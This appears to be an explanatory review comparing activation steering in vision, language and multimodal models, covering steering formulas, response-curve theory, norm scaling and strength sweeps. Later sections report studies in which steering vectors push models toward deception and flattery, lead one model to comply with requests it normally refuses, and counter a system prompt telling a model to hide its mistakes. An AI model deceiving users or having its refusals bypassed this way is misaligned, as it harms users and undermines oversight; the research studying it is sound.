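# Does activation steering behave the same in vision, language and multimodal models?

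## What activation steering is, and what "behaving the same" would mean

Activation steering changes what a neural network does by editing its activations, the intermediate results it computes between input and output, while it runs. Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Activations*, place it alongside the two better-known ways of adapting a model, fine-tuning and prompting. Fine-tuning changes the network's weights and prompting changes its input, while steering leaves both unchanged.

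The idea began with early image generators, where researchers found that moving an internal point along a straight line could change, say, a facial expression. In 2017, researchers found that they could set the mood of the text a model produced by fixing the value of one unit, the "sentiment neuron". Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cross-Modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* that people have since mostly studied the two modalities (kinds of data, here text and images) separately. Whether a lesson learned on a chatbot holds for an image generator is therefore an open question, and it will be hard to answer until researchers agree on what to measure.

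### The basic edit

A network of the kind discussed here first cuts its input into pieces. For text the pieces are tokens (words or fragments of words), and for images they are usually small square patches. The network then passes the pieces through a stack of layers. At each layer it holds one long list of numbers per piece, often several thousand of them, and this list is the activation. In a transformer, the design behind most current models, every layer adds its own contribution to a running total called the residual stream. Steering slips in one more contribution:

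h′ = h + αv

Here h is the activation at some layer, v is the steering vector (a direction in activation space) and α is the steering strength. A negative α pushes the activation the opposite way, and α = 0 gives the unsteered control. The formula relies on the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that models encode high-level concepts as directions in activation space.

In *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), for example, experimenters steered a language model by adding a vector of length one at layer 40, at every token position, while the model generated its answer. They had the model always pick its most likely next token, so that any difference between two outputs came from α alone.

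### Finding a direction

The simplest way to compute a steering vector is the difference of means, which subtracts the average activation on examples that lack a concept from the average on examples that have it. Zeng and colleagues did this with 100 pairs of sentences such as "a chef is happy" and "a chef is sad", taking the activation at the last token. For images, they generated a picture, used an editing model to shift it towards each end of the concept, and averaged the activations over all the image's tokens. The method therefore requires a choice of token positions, and they chose differently for text and images.

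A linear probe is a small classifier that multiplies an activation by a list of learned weights to estimate whether a concept is present. Those weights are also a direction, so one can add them to an activation like any other steering vector.

The third source is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network trained to rewrite each activation as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each direction is a "feature", and its weight in the sum is the feature's activation. The number of active features varies between models. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) reports 300 to 700 per image patch in CLIP, against 20 to 50 per token in the language model GPT-2, so one feature is a smaller share of the total in CLIP.

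Methods for finding a steering vector differ in how well they steer. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared them on two Gemma-2 language models. Difference of means and the linear probe were equally good at detecting concepts (0.94 each, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing), but as steering vectors they scored 0.24 and 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 2. SAE features scored 0.17 and simple prompting scored 0.89. A direction that detects a concept well can therefore steer poorly. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) has since challenged the low SAE score, finding that SAE features come close to a standard form of fine-tuning on the same benchmark when labelled examples are used to choose and name the features. Comparing an SAE study on images with a difference-of-means study on text means comparing two methods as well as two modalities.

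### Applying it

Adding αv shifts every input's activations by the same amount, while clamping sets a feature's activation to a fixed value. Clamping a feature from f to s amounts to adding (s − f) times the feature's direction, so the edit is small for inputs that already express the concept strongly and large for inputs that lack it.

Projecting out removes the direction entirely. The edit is h′ = h − (h·v̂)v̂, where v̂ is the vector scaled to length one, and there is no strength to set. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) treats h·v̂ as a measure of how strongly the feature is present, provided the other features lie nearly at right angles to it. When they don't, projecting out also removes part of them.

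### The kinds of model

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a probability for each of a fixed list of classes. The experimenter edits the activations at a layer's positions, each of which corresponds to a region of the picture, and observes how the class probabilities change.

CLIP pairs an image encoder with a text encoder, trained contrastively so that a picture and its caption get nearby vectors in a shared space. To classify an image, one encodes a caption such as "A photo of a tabby cat" for each candidate class and picks the caption closest to the image, so the list of classes doesn't have to be fixed in advance. The image encoder works on patches plus one extra position, the CLS token, which serves as the output. Joseph and colleagues clamped SAE features on all patches and measured how the probabilities shifted over a vocabulary of about 5,000 words. *Beyond Interpretability*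 (2025) edits only the CLS token and reports how often the top guess is right.

A diffusion model makes a picture by starting from noise and removing it over several steps, guided by a text prompt. The steering edit has to be repeated at every step. In *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations*, Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues (2024) steered two such models, SDXL and FLUX, in versions that need only four steps. They used CLIP to judge whether the intended style had appeared and whether the picture still matched its prompt.

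A language model generates text by repeatedly predicting the next token. Researchers can add the steering vector at the last token of the prompt or at every token. An AI judge usually rates the resulting text.

A vision-language model (VLM) takes in images and text and writes text. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (Lee, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) uses an image encoder to turn the picture into patch vectors and a small "projector" to convert those into the language model's format. The language model then processes them exactly like words. An experimenter can therefore steer the image patches, the text tokens or both.

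A unified multimodal model generates both text and images. The three that Zeng and colleagues tested, UniAR, Emu3.5 and Liquid, use one set of weights to produce words and pieces of images as tokens in one stream, so the same code can add the same vector to either kind of token.

### Four points of comparison

The response curve plots the size of the effect against steering strength. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) shows typical curves, plotting an AI judge's estimate of the probability that the text expresses depression, joy or evil against the strength, α. A curve can rise steadily, level off, or rise and then fall once the output becomes incoherent.

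Side effects are any changes other than the intended one. In text, they are usually lost fluency or lower scores on a general exam. In images, they are malformed objects or a picture that no longer fits its prompt. The useful comparison across models is how much damage steering has done at the strength where its intended effect peaks.

Steering can also differ in how consistently it works across inputs. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) notes that effectiveness varies with the concept, the wording of the prompt, the dataset and the layer. Variation within one dataset is a more serious problem. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) cites a 2024 finding by Tan and colleagues that a vector can work on some inputs and fail, weaken or reverse on others. Inputs on which the effect reverses are called anti-steerable, and averages hide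 them. In an invented example, an average shift of +0.2 could mean that every input moved by +0.2, or that 60% moved by +1 and 40% by −1.

The last point is transfer between modalities. Zeng and colleagues measure it as cross-modal recovery: the effect of a vector taken from the other modality, divided by the effect of a vector from the same modality. A value of 1 means the two vectors work equally well. Transfer is far from guaranteed, because text and image activations sit in separate regions of activation space (the modality gap). A weaker kind of transfer uses a separate vector for each modality and requires only that a concept that steers reliably in text also steers reliably in images.

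Two models can behave the same on one of these points but not on another. For example, both might have an S-shaped curve, while one has many anti-steerable inputs and the other has almost none.

### Why α = 5 means nothing by itself

*When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) notes that researchers conventionally report strength in raw units. Two lengths distort this measure. One is the length of v, which can vary when v is a raw difference of means, so many studies rescale it to length one. *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (2026) does this so that α alone sets the size of the edit.

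That leaves the length of the activation being edited, its norm. Take two invented models, each steered with α = 5 and a vector of length one, at right angles to the activation:

| Invented example | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Norm of the activation | 10 | 200 |
| Size of the edit (α = 5) | 5 | 5 |
| Edit as a fraction of the norm | 0.5 | 0.025 |
| Angle by which the activation turns | 27° | 1.4° |
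| α needed for a fraction of 0.1 | 1 | 20 |

The same α produces a large change in one model and a small change in the other. Expressing strength as a fraction c of the activation's norm, so that h′ = h + c‖h‖v̂, puts both on the same scale.

*Angular Steering* (2025) reports that activation norms grow exponentially with depth in every language model it tested, and at different rates even within one model family. In a 2-billion-parameter model examined in *Look Before You Steer* (2026), the norm was about 75 at layer 22 and about 188 at layer 24. That study scaled steering strength to the norm, so the same coefficients pushed about 2.5 times harder at the deeper layer, and the text lost coherence. The best strength can also vary between models. When Rodríguez and colleagues tuned an older additive method to reduce toxic text, it worked best at a strength of 8 on one language model and 3 on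 another.

The size of a steering edit can sensibly be measured relative to more than one norm. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) divides by each activation's own norm, while *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) uses a typical norm for the layer. The choice hardly matters in most language models. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) measured last-token norms on 5,918 question-answer pairs and found that, past the first three layers, their standard deviation was at most 15% of the mean in all eight models. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) found that norms were much less uniform in Gemma models than in Llama or Qwen. It also found that probes given only the norm did little better than chance at detecting concepts, which supports measuring an edit by how far it turns the activation.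 All of this evidence comes from text. Joseph and colleagues describe high-norm patches alongside a low-norm CLS token in CLIP, so a single typical norm looks less reliable there.

A third yardstick is the natural distance between examples with and without the concept. In *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), a study of fear-related steering in a VLM, the norms at the relevant layers ran from 244 to 391, but the raw difference-of-means vectors were only 33 to 59 long. An edit of one full norm would have been about seven times as long as those vectors.

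Normalising by length seems to solve the problem only partly, judging by Zeng and colleagues' figures. For each model, they searched for the range of α that runs just past the point where outputs break down, always using vectors of length one. The ranges below are for vectors used in their own modality.

| Model | Range of α, text | Range of α, images | Text range ÷ image range | Text norm ÷ image norm |
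|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAR | ±100 | ±10 | 10 | about 1 |
| Emu3.5 | ±25 | ±1.5 | 17 | about 19 |
| Liquid | ±25 | ±0.5 | 50 | about 3 |

In Emu3.5, the difference in norm is large enough to account for the whole gap. In UniAR it accounts for none of it, and in Liquid it leaves a factor of about 17 unexplained. Zeng and colleagues avoid this problem by plotting each curve against its own usable range, which makes the curves' shapes comparable but removes any difference in how much steering each modality tolerates.

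### The measures at the output differ too

A class probability cannot exceed 1, so a curve that flattens near the top may reflect only this limit and not the activations. Studies that use AI judges also differ in how they score outputs. Wu and colleagues have a judge score concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency from 0 to 2 each, then combine the scores so that a zero on any one gives zero overall. Zeng and colleagues instruct their judge to ignore quality and decide only which of two outputs shows more of the concept. A garbled text that repeats "happy" forty times fails Wu's test but can pass Zeng's. Zeng's judge also agrees with human raters only moderately well (a Cohen's kappa of 0.62, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

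Image similarity scores can give yet another result for the same model. When Zeng and colleagues steered Emu3.5 and Liquid with image-derived vectors, the judge spotted the intended change in a bit over 40% of comparisons, averaged over steering strengths. The same kind of steering moved the images only a few points out of 100 towards the intended pole on DreamSim, a learned measure of how alike two pictures look.

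Using one judge for both modalities doesn't quite fix this either. Zeng and colleagues had their judge score text quality as 0, 1 or 2. When it used the same scale on images, it gave nearly all of them a 1, so they had to replace the numbers with the words "intact", "partly broken" and "broken".

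## What theory predicts about strength and effect

Of the four points of comparison, the response curve is the easiest to predict, because in some models its shape follows from a few lines of algebra. The algebra starts from the linear representation hypothesis, which *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes is "not one hypothesis but a family". In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted 2 new papers using the phrase in 2022 and 447 in 2025. Many of those papers assume the hypothesis to justify a probe, an SAE or a steering vector, and don't test it.

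As a claim about every concept, the hypothesis is false, since researchers have found concepts that models store as circles and spirals. As a claim about some concepts, it is nearly impossible to refute. What matters for steering is which of these statements is true of the concept at hand:

- A linear probe can read the concept off the activation.
- Adding the concept's direction to the activation makes the concept appear in the output.
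- Equal increases in α produce equal changes in the output.

A probe that accurately reads a concept from a model's activations may not steer that concept accurately. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) gives the example of a "cat" direction and a "happy" direction that are not at right angles. A "cat" probe that ignores happiness must then point in a different direction from "cat" itself. With invented numbers, suppose "cat" is (1, 0) and "happy" is (0.6, 0.8). The probe (1, −0.75) gives exactly 1 for "cat" and 0 for "happy", so it reads "cat" perfectly. But adding it to an activation adds 1.56 units of "cat" and removes 0.94 units of "happy". This may partly explain the low steering scores of the linear probes that Wu and colleagues tested.

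The formal definition of a concept direction does not guarantee that equal steps along it have equal effects. Nguyen and Leng (2025) restate the definition in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*: moving along the direction must make the concept more likely and leave unchanged any concept that can vary independently of it. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) writes the first condition as an inequality in which the concept's probability is higher after the edit than before. Neither condition fixes how much more likely the concept becomes. The proofs behind the definition also cover only a model's last layer, as the survey by Lee and colleagues points out, whereas most people steer in the middle layers.

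### Why the curve should be S-shaped

Suppose a network's last step gives each possible output a score, by multiplying the activation h by that output's own list of weights w and adding a constant. A softmax then turns scores into probabilities: it raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total. With two outputs, A and B, the probability of A depends only on the gap g between their scores:

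p(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−g))

Adding αv to h changes A's score by α(w_A·v) and B's score by α(w_B·v), so the gap becomes

g(α) = g₀ + kα, where k = (w_A − w_B)·v

and g₀ is the gap without steering. Substituting this into the first formula gives a logistic curve, which is S-shaped. The gap is also the log-odds, the logarithm of p(A)/p(B). Here is an invented case with g₀ = −3 and k = 1:

| α | Gap | Probability of A | Change from the previous step |
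|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | 0.05 | |
| 1 | −2 | 0.12 | +0.07 |
| 2 | −1 | 0.27 | +0.15 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.50 | +0.23 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.73 | +0.23 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.88 | +0.15 |
| 6 | 3 | 0.95 | +0.07 |

Equal steps in α give equal steps in log-odds but very unequal steps in probability. Researchers studying the same model could therefore disagree about whether its response is linear just because some plot log-odds and others plot probabilities.

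The derivation does not depend on the kind of data. An image classifier's final layer scores a list of classes and a language model's scores every token in its vocabulary, but both multiply by weights and apply a softmax. If the edit comes after the last normalisation, the odds of "tabby" against "beagle" follow the same formula as the odds of "happy" against "sad". However, a classifier chooses once per picture, while a language model chooses again at every token. If a judge accepts any text containing a related word, a 5% chance of such a word at each token becomes a 64% chance over 20 tokens (treating the tokens as independent). The curve for whole texts can therefore rise at a much lower steering strength than the curve for single tokens.

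The formula also predicts that the same vector will change the probability by different amounts on different inputs. With k = 1 and α = 3, an input that starts at a gap of −3 goes from a probability of 0.05 to 0.50. One that starts at −8 stays below 0.01, and one that starts at +2 goes from 0.88 to 0.99. A vector can therefore look unreliable even when it shifts every input's log-odds by exactly the same amount. At the last layer, it can't move the gap in opposite directions on different inputs, because k has the same sign for all of them. If anti-steerable inputs show up in the log-odds, something between the edit and the output has to be the cause.

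### Does the curve survive the layers in between?

The layers after a mid-network edit are nonlinear, so k could change with α or with the input. Two studies suggest that k stays fairly constant on average, within limits.

In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) steered Llama-3.1-8B towards personas such as narcissism, using difference-of-means vectors, and asked it whether various statements were things it would say. In their mathematical model, each unit of steering strength adds a constant to the log-odds. Examples in the prompt add to the same log-odds, so a longer prompt moves the starting point g₀. Across five persona datasets, the predictions for steering strengths left out of the fit had a correlation of 0.98 with the measured probabilities.

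The fit is impressive, but it only covers strengths from −3 to 3 (−1.5 to 1.5 for two of the datasets). Bigelow and colleagues chose these limits because the response changes steadily within them. They also fitted averages over many prompts, which would hide any anti-steerable inputs. In some other models, such as phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect.

In *Time in the Residual Stream*, Gupta and Shenk (2026) report an even closer fit for "temporal horizon", the difference between a task for this afternoon and one for five years from now. They swept the steering coefficient from 0 to 1 in ten steps, at every layer of seven language models, for prompts that named a time and prompts that only implied one. The logistic function fitted the resulting 468 curves with a median R² of 0.99999.

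Some of that precision comes from how they measured the effect. They let the edited activation run through the remaining layers and then applied a linear probe to the final layer, rather than looking at what the model wrote. The probe turns its score into a probability with a logistic function, so the curve is logistic whenever the final activation moves steadily along the probe's direction. The result is good evidence that later layers pass the shift on almost linearly for coefficients up to 1, but it is much weaker evidence about the model's behaviour and doesn't cover overshooting.

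The curves were all logistic, but they differed a lot in steepness. For prompts that named a time, the median midpoint was 0.33 and the median steepness 13.4, and a curve with those values climbs from 10% to 90% between coefficients of about 0.17 and 0.49. For prompts that implied a time, the medians were 0.47 and 6.8, and the same climb runs from about 0.15 to 0.79. A coefficient of 0.4 would therefore be past the midpoint of the first curve but short of the midpoint of the second. Steepness also roughly tripled from the earliest quarter of the layers to the last. Gemma2-2B had no midpoint to measure on the implied prompts because it gave "long" a probability of 0.93 before any steering.

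### More than two outputs

A real vocabulary has thousands of tokens, whose probabilities must sum to one. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau study what this implies for steering in a simple setting. They divide the vocabulary into separate concepts of equal size, and each context contains tokens from only one concept. A token has one probability after contexts that share its concept and a lower one after all others. In place of a network's layers, the model has a freely adjustable activation for each context, which it multiplies by a matrix of output weights. They assume that the model has learned the training probabilities perfectly, and they steer it with a difference of means.

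Steering then does something simple to each token z:

new probability of z ∝ p(z) · e^(αM(z))

M(z) is the token's average log-probability after contexts with the target concept, minus its average log-probability after the contexts used for comparison. It is positive for target tokens and negative for all the others. Suppose, in an invented example, that after gloomy contexts the next word is "ecstatic", "happy", "here" or "sad" with probabilities 0.01, 0.09, 0.40 and 0.50. After joyful contexts the probabilities are 0.10, 0.40, 0.38 and 0.12. Steering a gloomy context towards joy gives:

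| α | ecstatic | happy | here | sad | Joy in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

At α = 1, the gloomy context becomes identical to the joyful one. The table also shows the pattern that Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove in general. Most tokens rise to a peak and then fall, and off-target tokens peak before target tokens. For example, "here" peaks near α = 0.5 and "happy" near α = 2. The exceptions are the token with the highest value of M, "ecstatic", which keeps rising as α grows, and the token with the lowest, "sad", which only falls.

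A token's probability rises as long as its M is above the average M, weighted by the current probabilities, and steering keeps raising that average. "Here" gains probability at first only because "sad" is losing it. So even in this idealised model, weak steering towards joy makes an unrelated word more likely, and strong steering puts nearly all the probability on very few words.

The target concept's total probability follows an S-shaped curve that is only approximately logistic, because the mix of tokens inside and outside the concept changes with α. In the table, the log-odds of joy rise by 2.20 over the first unit of α, by 1.96 over the second and by about 2.03 per unit after that. In noisy data, this would be hard to distinguish from a logistic curve.

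Theorists disagree about what happens to the other concepts. An earlier theory by Park and colleagues assumes that different concepts' directions are at right angles, and predicts that the other concepts stay constant. In Taimeskhanov and colleagues' theory, they can fall or vanish. Taimeskhanov and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the models' assumptions. Both patterns probably occur, depending on how much a concept's direction overlaps with the target's.

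### The cost of steering, and the limit

The same paper has a theorem about cross-entropy, the usual measure of how badly a language model predicts text. For small α, steering raises it by

½ · α² · (the variance of M, averaged over contexts)

The increase in loss has no term linear in α, because a perfectly trained model is already at the minimum of its loss curve, where small moves barely change the loss. For the gloomy context in the example, the loss rises by about 0.47α², while the probability of joy at first rises by about 0.21α. Doubling a small α thus doubles the benefit and quadruples the damage. If real models behave like this, gentle steering should do little damage in any modality, and two models would differ mainly in how large α can get before the squared damage matches the linear benefit.

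The simple model is misleading when α is very large, because it lacks the normalisation layers that real transformers have. Each of a transformer's layers rescales its input before using it, so the amount the layer adds stays bounded while αv keeps growing and eventually becomes much larger than everything else in the residual stream. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that the output then approaches a fixed set of probabilities that depends on v and not on the prompt. Cross-entropy stops rising, and the concept's probability settles at whatever v produces by itself, which need not be close to 1. The S-curve therefore describes, at best, the middle of the range of α.

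Tests of these predictions covered eleven language models, from a one-layer network with 9 million parameters to Qwen3-8B, and twelve concepts, including joy, evil, lying and medicine. The cross-entropy results were the clearest. On a million tokens of web text, every model showed a U-shape around α = 0 and a plateau further out. The predicted rise and fall of individual tokens also appeared throughout, although steering early layers often promoted tokens unrelated to the concept.

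The predicted S-curve matched the results less well. A judge model assessed 32 completions of each of 12 prompts at each strength, and the predicted shape was "more often true than false". Steering early layers gave erratic curves, Llama 2 was less consistent than the other models, and the concept of lying gave messier curves than joy. Some curves rose, dipped and rose again. In the case the researchers traced, the judge had counted words like "cold" and "sad" as evil, and a stricter judge prompt removed most of the first rise. The judge also did not assess text quality, as Zeng and colleagues' judge did not, and it accepted any word related to the concept.

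### Concepts that bend

The predictions so far concern concepts with two ends. Many concepts also have ordered states in between, and steering in a straight line may miss them. *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Butt, Skierś and colleagues, 2026) explains that a concept can be linearly identifiable without being linearly traversable. It is identifiable if a probe can pick out each state, and traversable if moving in a straight line passes through the states in order.

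The standard example is the days of the week. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels et al., 2024) found that language models arrange the seven days in a circle, and that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use the circle to do sums such as "two days after Monday". On a perfect circle, the step from Monday to Tuesday points in a different direction from the step from Thursday to Friday. Adding the Monday-to-Tuesday vector to Thursday therefore lands outside the circle and slightly back towards Wednesday, and no steering strength α would make that vector lead from Thursday to Friday.

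Several groups have therefore tried steering along curves. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, draw a smooth curve through the average activation for each state and move along it. They report that distances along the curve match distances between the model's output probabilities, so equal steps along the curve, rather than along a straight line, would produce equal changes in those probabilities. *Curveball Steering* (2026) maps activations into a space where the curve becomes straight, edits them there and maps the result back.

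It isn't clear, though, that the points between days on the weekday circle mean anything. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, moved Llama-3.1-8B's activations around this circle at constant speed. At layer 2, the output hardly changed near each day, then changed quickly on the way to the next. The response was much smoother at layer 28, which is close to the output and is the depth at which the earlier smooth result was found.

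They also checked whether something else, such as the time of day, might fill the gaps between days. Naming an hour moved a day's activation by at most 6.3° around the circle, while neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart. Phrases like "very rainy" moved it about as far as naming an hour did. Steering along the circle had almost no effect on the hour the model predicted. This evidence suggests that the circle is closer to seven separate states than to a continuous range, so even a perfectly curved path would produce sudden changes.

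Models also represent temporal horizon along a curve, but following that curve when steering makes little difference. Equal steps in the representation correspond to equal ratios of time, so activations move about as far between one day and ten days as between one year and ten years. Gupta and Shenk compared straight and curved paths in 14 combinations of model and prompt type, and the curved path did better in only three. Curvature is therefore a reason to test straight-line steering, but it doesn't imply that such steering will fail.

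### Which predictions need a softmax

The logistic curve, the rise and fall of individual tokens and the S-shaped total all arise because the probabilities of the options must sum to one. The same patterns should therefore appear in image classifiers as much as in language models, and in each token choice of a model that generates images by picking tokens from a softmax. However, a visible property such as a smile depends on many of those choices at once.

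A diffusion model has no such competition. At each step it outputs an estimate of the noise to remove, as a long list of numbers that are not capped at 1. An edit just before a linear final layer would change those numbers in direct proportion to α, and the sampler would then feed the altered picture into the next step. The algebra gives no reason to expect an S-curve in the picture itself. If one appears, it may come from the measurement, since a CLIP classifier's probabilities and a judge's yes-or-no answers both flatten at the ends. It may also arise because the model's intermediate states lie off the straight line, which Butt and colleagues find happens in image generators too.

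Two of the predictions don't depend on the softmax. The first is that the damage from small edits grows with the square of their strength. This requires only that the model already minimises its training loss, and the same argument works for the squared error that diffusion models usually train on. The second is that the prompt loses its influence at large α. This results from normalisation layers and the residual stream, which transformer-based image generators also have. However, these generators often feed the prompt in again at every layer, so the proof would need reworking to apply to them.

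## Language models: strength sweeps, side effects and variation between inputs

Theory predicts that as the steering strength α increases, the steering effect rises along an S-shaped curve and the damage grows. It can't predict how far up the curve a chatbot gets before its text becomes incoherent. Experimenters measure this with a strength sweep, in which they fix the model, vector and layer, raise α in steps, and score the output at each step.

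### Effects that rise and then fall

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours at strengths from 1 to 20. The behaviours included style rules (double spacing), stock characters (a pirate, a vegan), personality traits, misaligned conduct (deception, flattering the user) and impressions of public figures (Marie Curie). For each behaviour, they wrote five prompts that encourage it and five that encourage its opposite or something neutral. They combined every prompt with 20 questions and computed a difference-of-means vector at layer 15. After they added the vector, GPT-4.1 scored each answer from 0 to 100 separately for the trait, coherence and relevance to the question.

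As steering strength increased, expression of most traits rose, peaked at low to moderate strengths and then declined. A minority of behaviours, mostly related to formatting, kept improving with stronger steering. Coherence and relevance fell throughout, approaching zero at the largest strengths. Across all trials, steered answers averaged 49 for coherence, compared with about 88 when the model was prompted for the behaviour instead of steered.

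The smallest strength in the sweep was already one full difference of means, so the sweep doesn't test the theory's claim that gentle steering has almost no side effects. At high strengths, the results do seem to contradict the idealised theory, which predicts that the concept's probability levels off, whereas the trait score drops. Much of that difference is probably due to how the judge scores the text. It can hardly detect a personality trait in a string of repeated words, so the trait score has to drop once the text becomes unreadable.

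Behaviours also differed in how high they peaked, but Bas and Novak's two rankings of them differ. In the sweep, stock characters and style rules reached the highest peaks, while personality traits and misaligned conduct peaked lower and faded sooner. In a separate comparison with prompting, personality traits averaged 90.8, well ahead of misaligned conduct at 71.3 and stock characters at 67.1. Public figures did worst in both rankings, and in the comparison they averaged 51.4 under steering and 89.1 under prompting. Because both rankings place public figures last, this is the safest of the paper's findings about types of behaviour.

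Bas and Novak explain this by saying that a vector can change how a model talks but can't supply the facts of Marie Curie's life. That may be right, but the experiment doesn't rule out a general loss of coherence, which would also do the most damage to impersonations that depend on getting facts right.

The position of a peak on the α axis is even harder to interpret than its height, because the vectors were plain differences of means, whose lengths can vary. For the vegan persona, vectors built from few examples peaked at low strengths, while vectors built from more examples kept improving at higher strengths. Bas and Novak attribute this to noise, which α multiplies along with the signal. But they also report that the raw difference between positive and negative examples shrinks as the sample grows. If the vector is shorter, it needs a larger α to produce the same edit, so the peak would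 move to a higher α even if noise had no effect.

A strength sweep on a newer, larger model produced the same hump and makes its cause easier to see. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on examples of insecure code, ran the fine-tuned and original models on the same 6,000 prompts, and averaged the differences in activation. It added the resulting vector to the original model at layers 0 to 15, then gave the steered model 313 requests from a standard safety test. Although the vector came from a narrow set of coding tasks, the steered model complied with many kinds of requests that it normally refuses. GPT-4o-mini scored each response's coherence from 0 to 100, and responses scoring above 50 passed.

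| α | Coherent responses (of 313) | Mean coherence | Coherent responses showing the unwanted conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 313 | 94 | 1 |
| 3 | 63 | 26 | 40 |
| 5 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The unwanted conduct peaked at 117 responses at α = 2.5, between the first two rows. The count in the last column then fell because it includes only coherent responses, and most of the incoherent ones had degenerated into things like repeated markup tags. At α = 3, nearly two-thirds of the responses that were still coherent showed the unwanted conduct, so the lower count doesn't mean that very strong steering makes the model safe again.

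A control experiment applied a vector from secure code at α = 3 to layers 22 to 25, where the insecure-code vector had produced unwanted conduct. The secure-code vector produced none, and all 313 responses stayed coherent. This suggests that the side effect depends on the vector's direction and not just on steering, but the experimenters didn't rescale either vector, so the secure-code vector may also have been shorter.

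### What steering does to exam results

In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) tested whether a steered model can still reason, since coherence scores only describe how the text reads. They used Auto Steer, a tool from the company Goodfire that turns a request such as "be funny" into an edit of several SAE features. They combined 14 such requests with 171 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, using three questions from each of its 57 subjects. The model had to reason in writing before it answered, and GPT-4o-mini scored the reasoning for behaviour and coherence on scales up to 5.

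| Model and condition | Behaviour | Coherence | Exam accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, control | 2.78 | 4.57 | 64.1% |
| Llama 8B, prompting | 2.98 | 4.63 | 66.2% |
| Llama 8B, Auto Steer | 3.34 | 2.24 | 46.3% |
| Llama 8B, both | 3.86 | 2.52 | 52.9% |
| Llama 70B, control | 3.09 | 4.95 | 85.5% |
| Llama 70B, prompting | 3.11 | 4.95 | 86.9% |
| Llama 70B, Auto Steer | 3.57 | 3.89 | 73.4% |
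| Llama 70B, both | 3.33 | 4.41 | 79.0% |

Steering lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 18 percentage points relative to the control, and the larger model's by 12. The drop varied greatly with the requested trait. Steering the 8B model to be diplomatic, which its exam answers already were, left accuracy at 61%. Accuracy fell to 32% when the model was steered to be humorous and to 25% when it was steered to be "educational", the level expected from guessing among four options.

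The requested behaviour, such as humour, can't be the main cause of the accuracy loss under steering. In the 8B model, steering and prompting together produced more of the requested behaviour than steering alone, and also higher accuracy. Sprejer and colleagues also reject this explanation, but because prompting for the same behaviours didn't reduce accuracy. That evidence is weaker, since prompting hardly changed the behaviour either, especially in the 70B model (3.11, against 3.09 for the control).

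Sprejer and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if the model failed to mark it in the required format, so the accuracy figures don't separate lost knowledge from formatting failures and may exaggerate the loss. They also tested only the tool's default strength. A lower strength might have kept much of the behaviour with a smaller loss of accuracy.

### Editing only the tokens that need it

Fixed addition, the usual αv edit, also changes tokens that already have the desired property. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce the damage by leaving those tokens unchanged. They mainly tested Llama-3.3-70B. They used a hostile system prompt to instruct it to cover up its own mistakes or to be cold towards users in distress, then used steering to try to counteract the prompt.

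They first trained a linear probe on 50 scenarios to separate honest from dishonest activations (or compassionate from dismissive ones). The probe supplies a direction v̂ and a boundary m. For each token, they compute the activation's position along the direction, ρ = h·v̂, and then apply

h′ = h + 2α(m − ρ)v̂ if ρ < m, and h′ = h otherwise.

With α = 1, this moves the activation to its mirror image on the other side of the boundary, so they call the method mirror projection. Tokens further short of the boundary get a larger push, and tokens already past it get none. At α = 4, the strength they chose for honesty, a token that starts 1 unit short of the boundary ends up 7 units beyond it. A second method, target projection, moves every token short of the boundary to the same point on the desired side.

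The table shows each method's scores at its best-performing strength and layer, and the change in MMLU accuracy from the unsteered model's 82.2%.

| Condition | Honesty (0–100) | MMLU change, honesty | Compassion (0–100) | MMLU change, compassion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile prompt, no steering | 24 | | 25 | |
| Fixed addition | 75 | about −13 | 78 | about −7 |
| Target projection | 77 | about −16 | 75 | about −4 |
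| Mirror projection | 62 | about −3 | 71 | about 0 |
| Good prompt, no steering | 93 | | 81 | |

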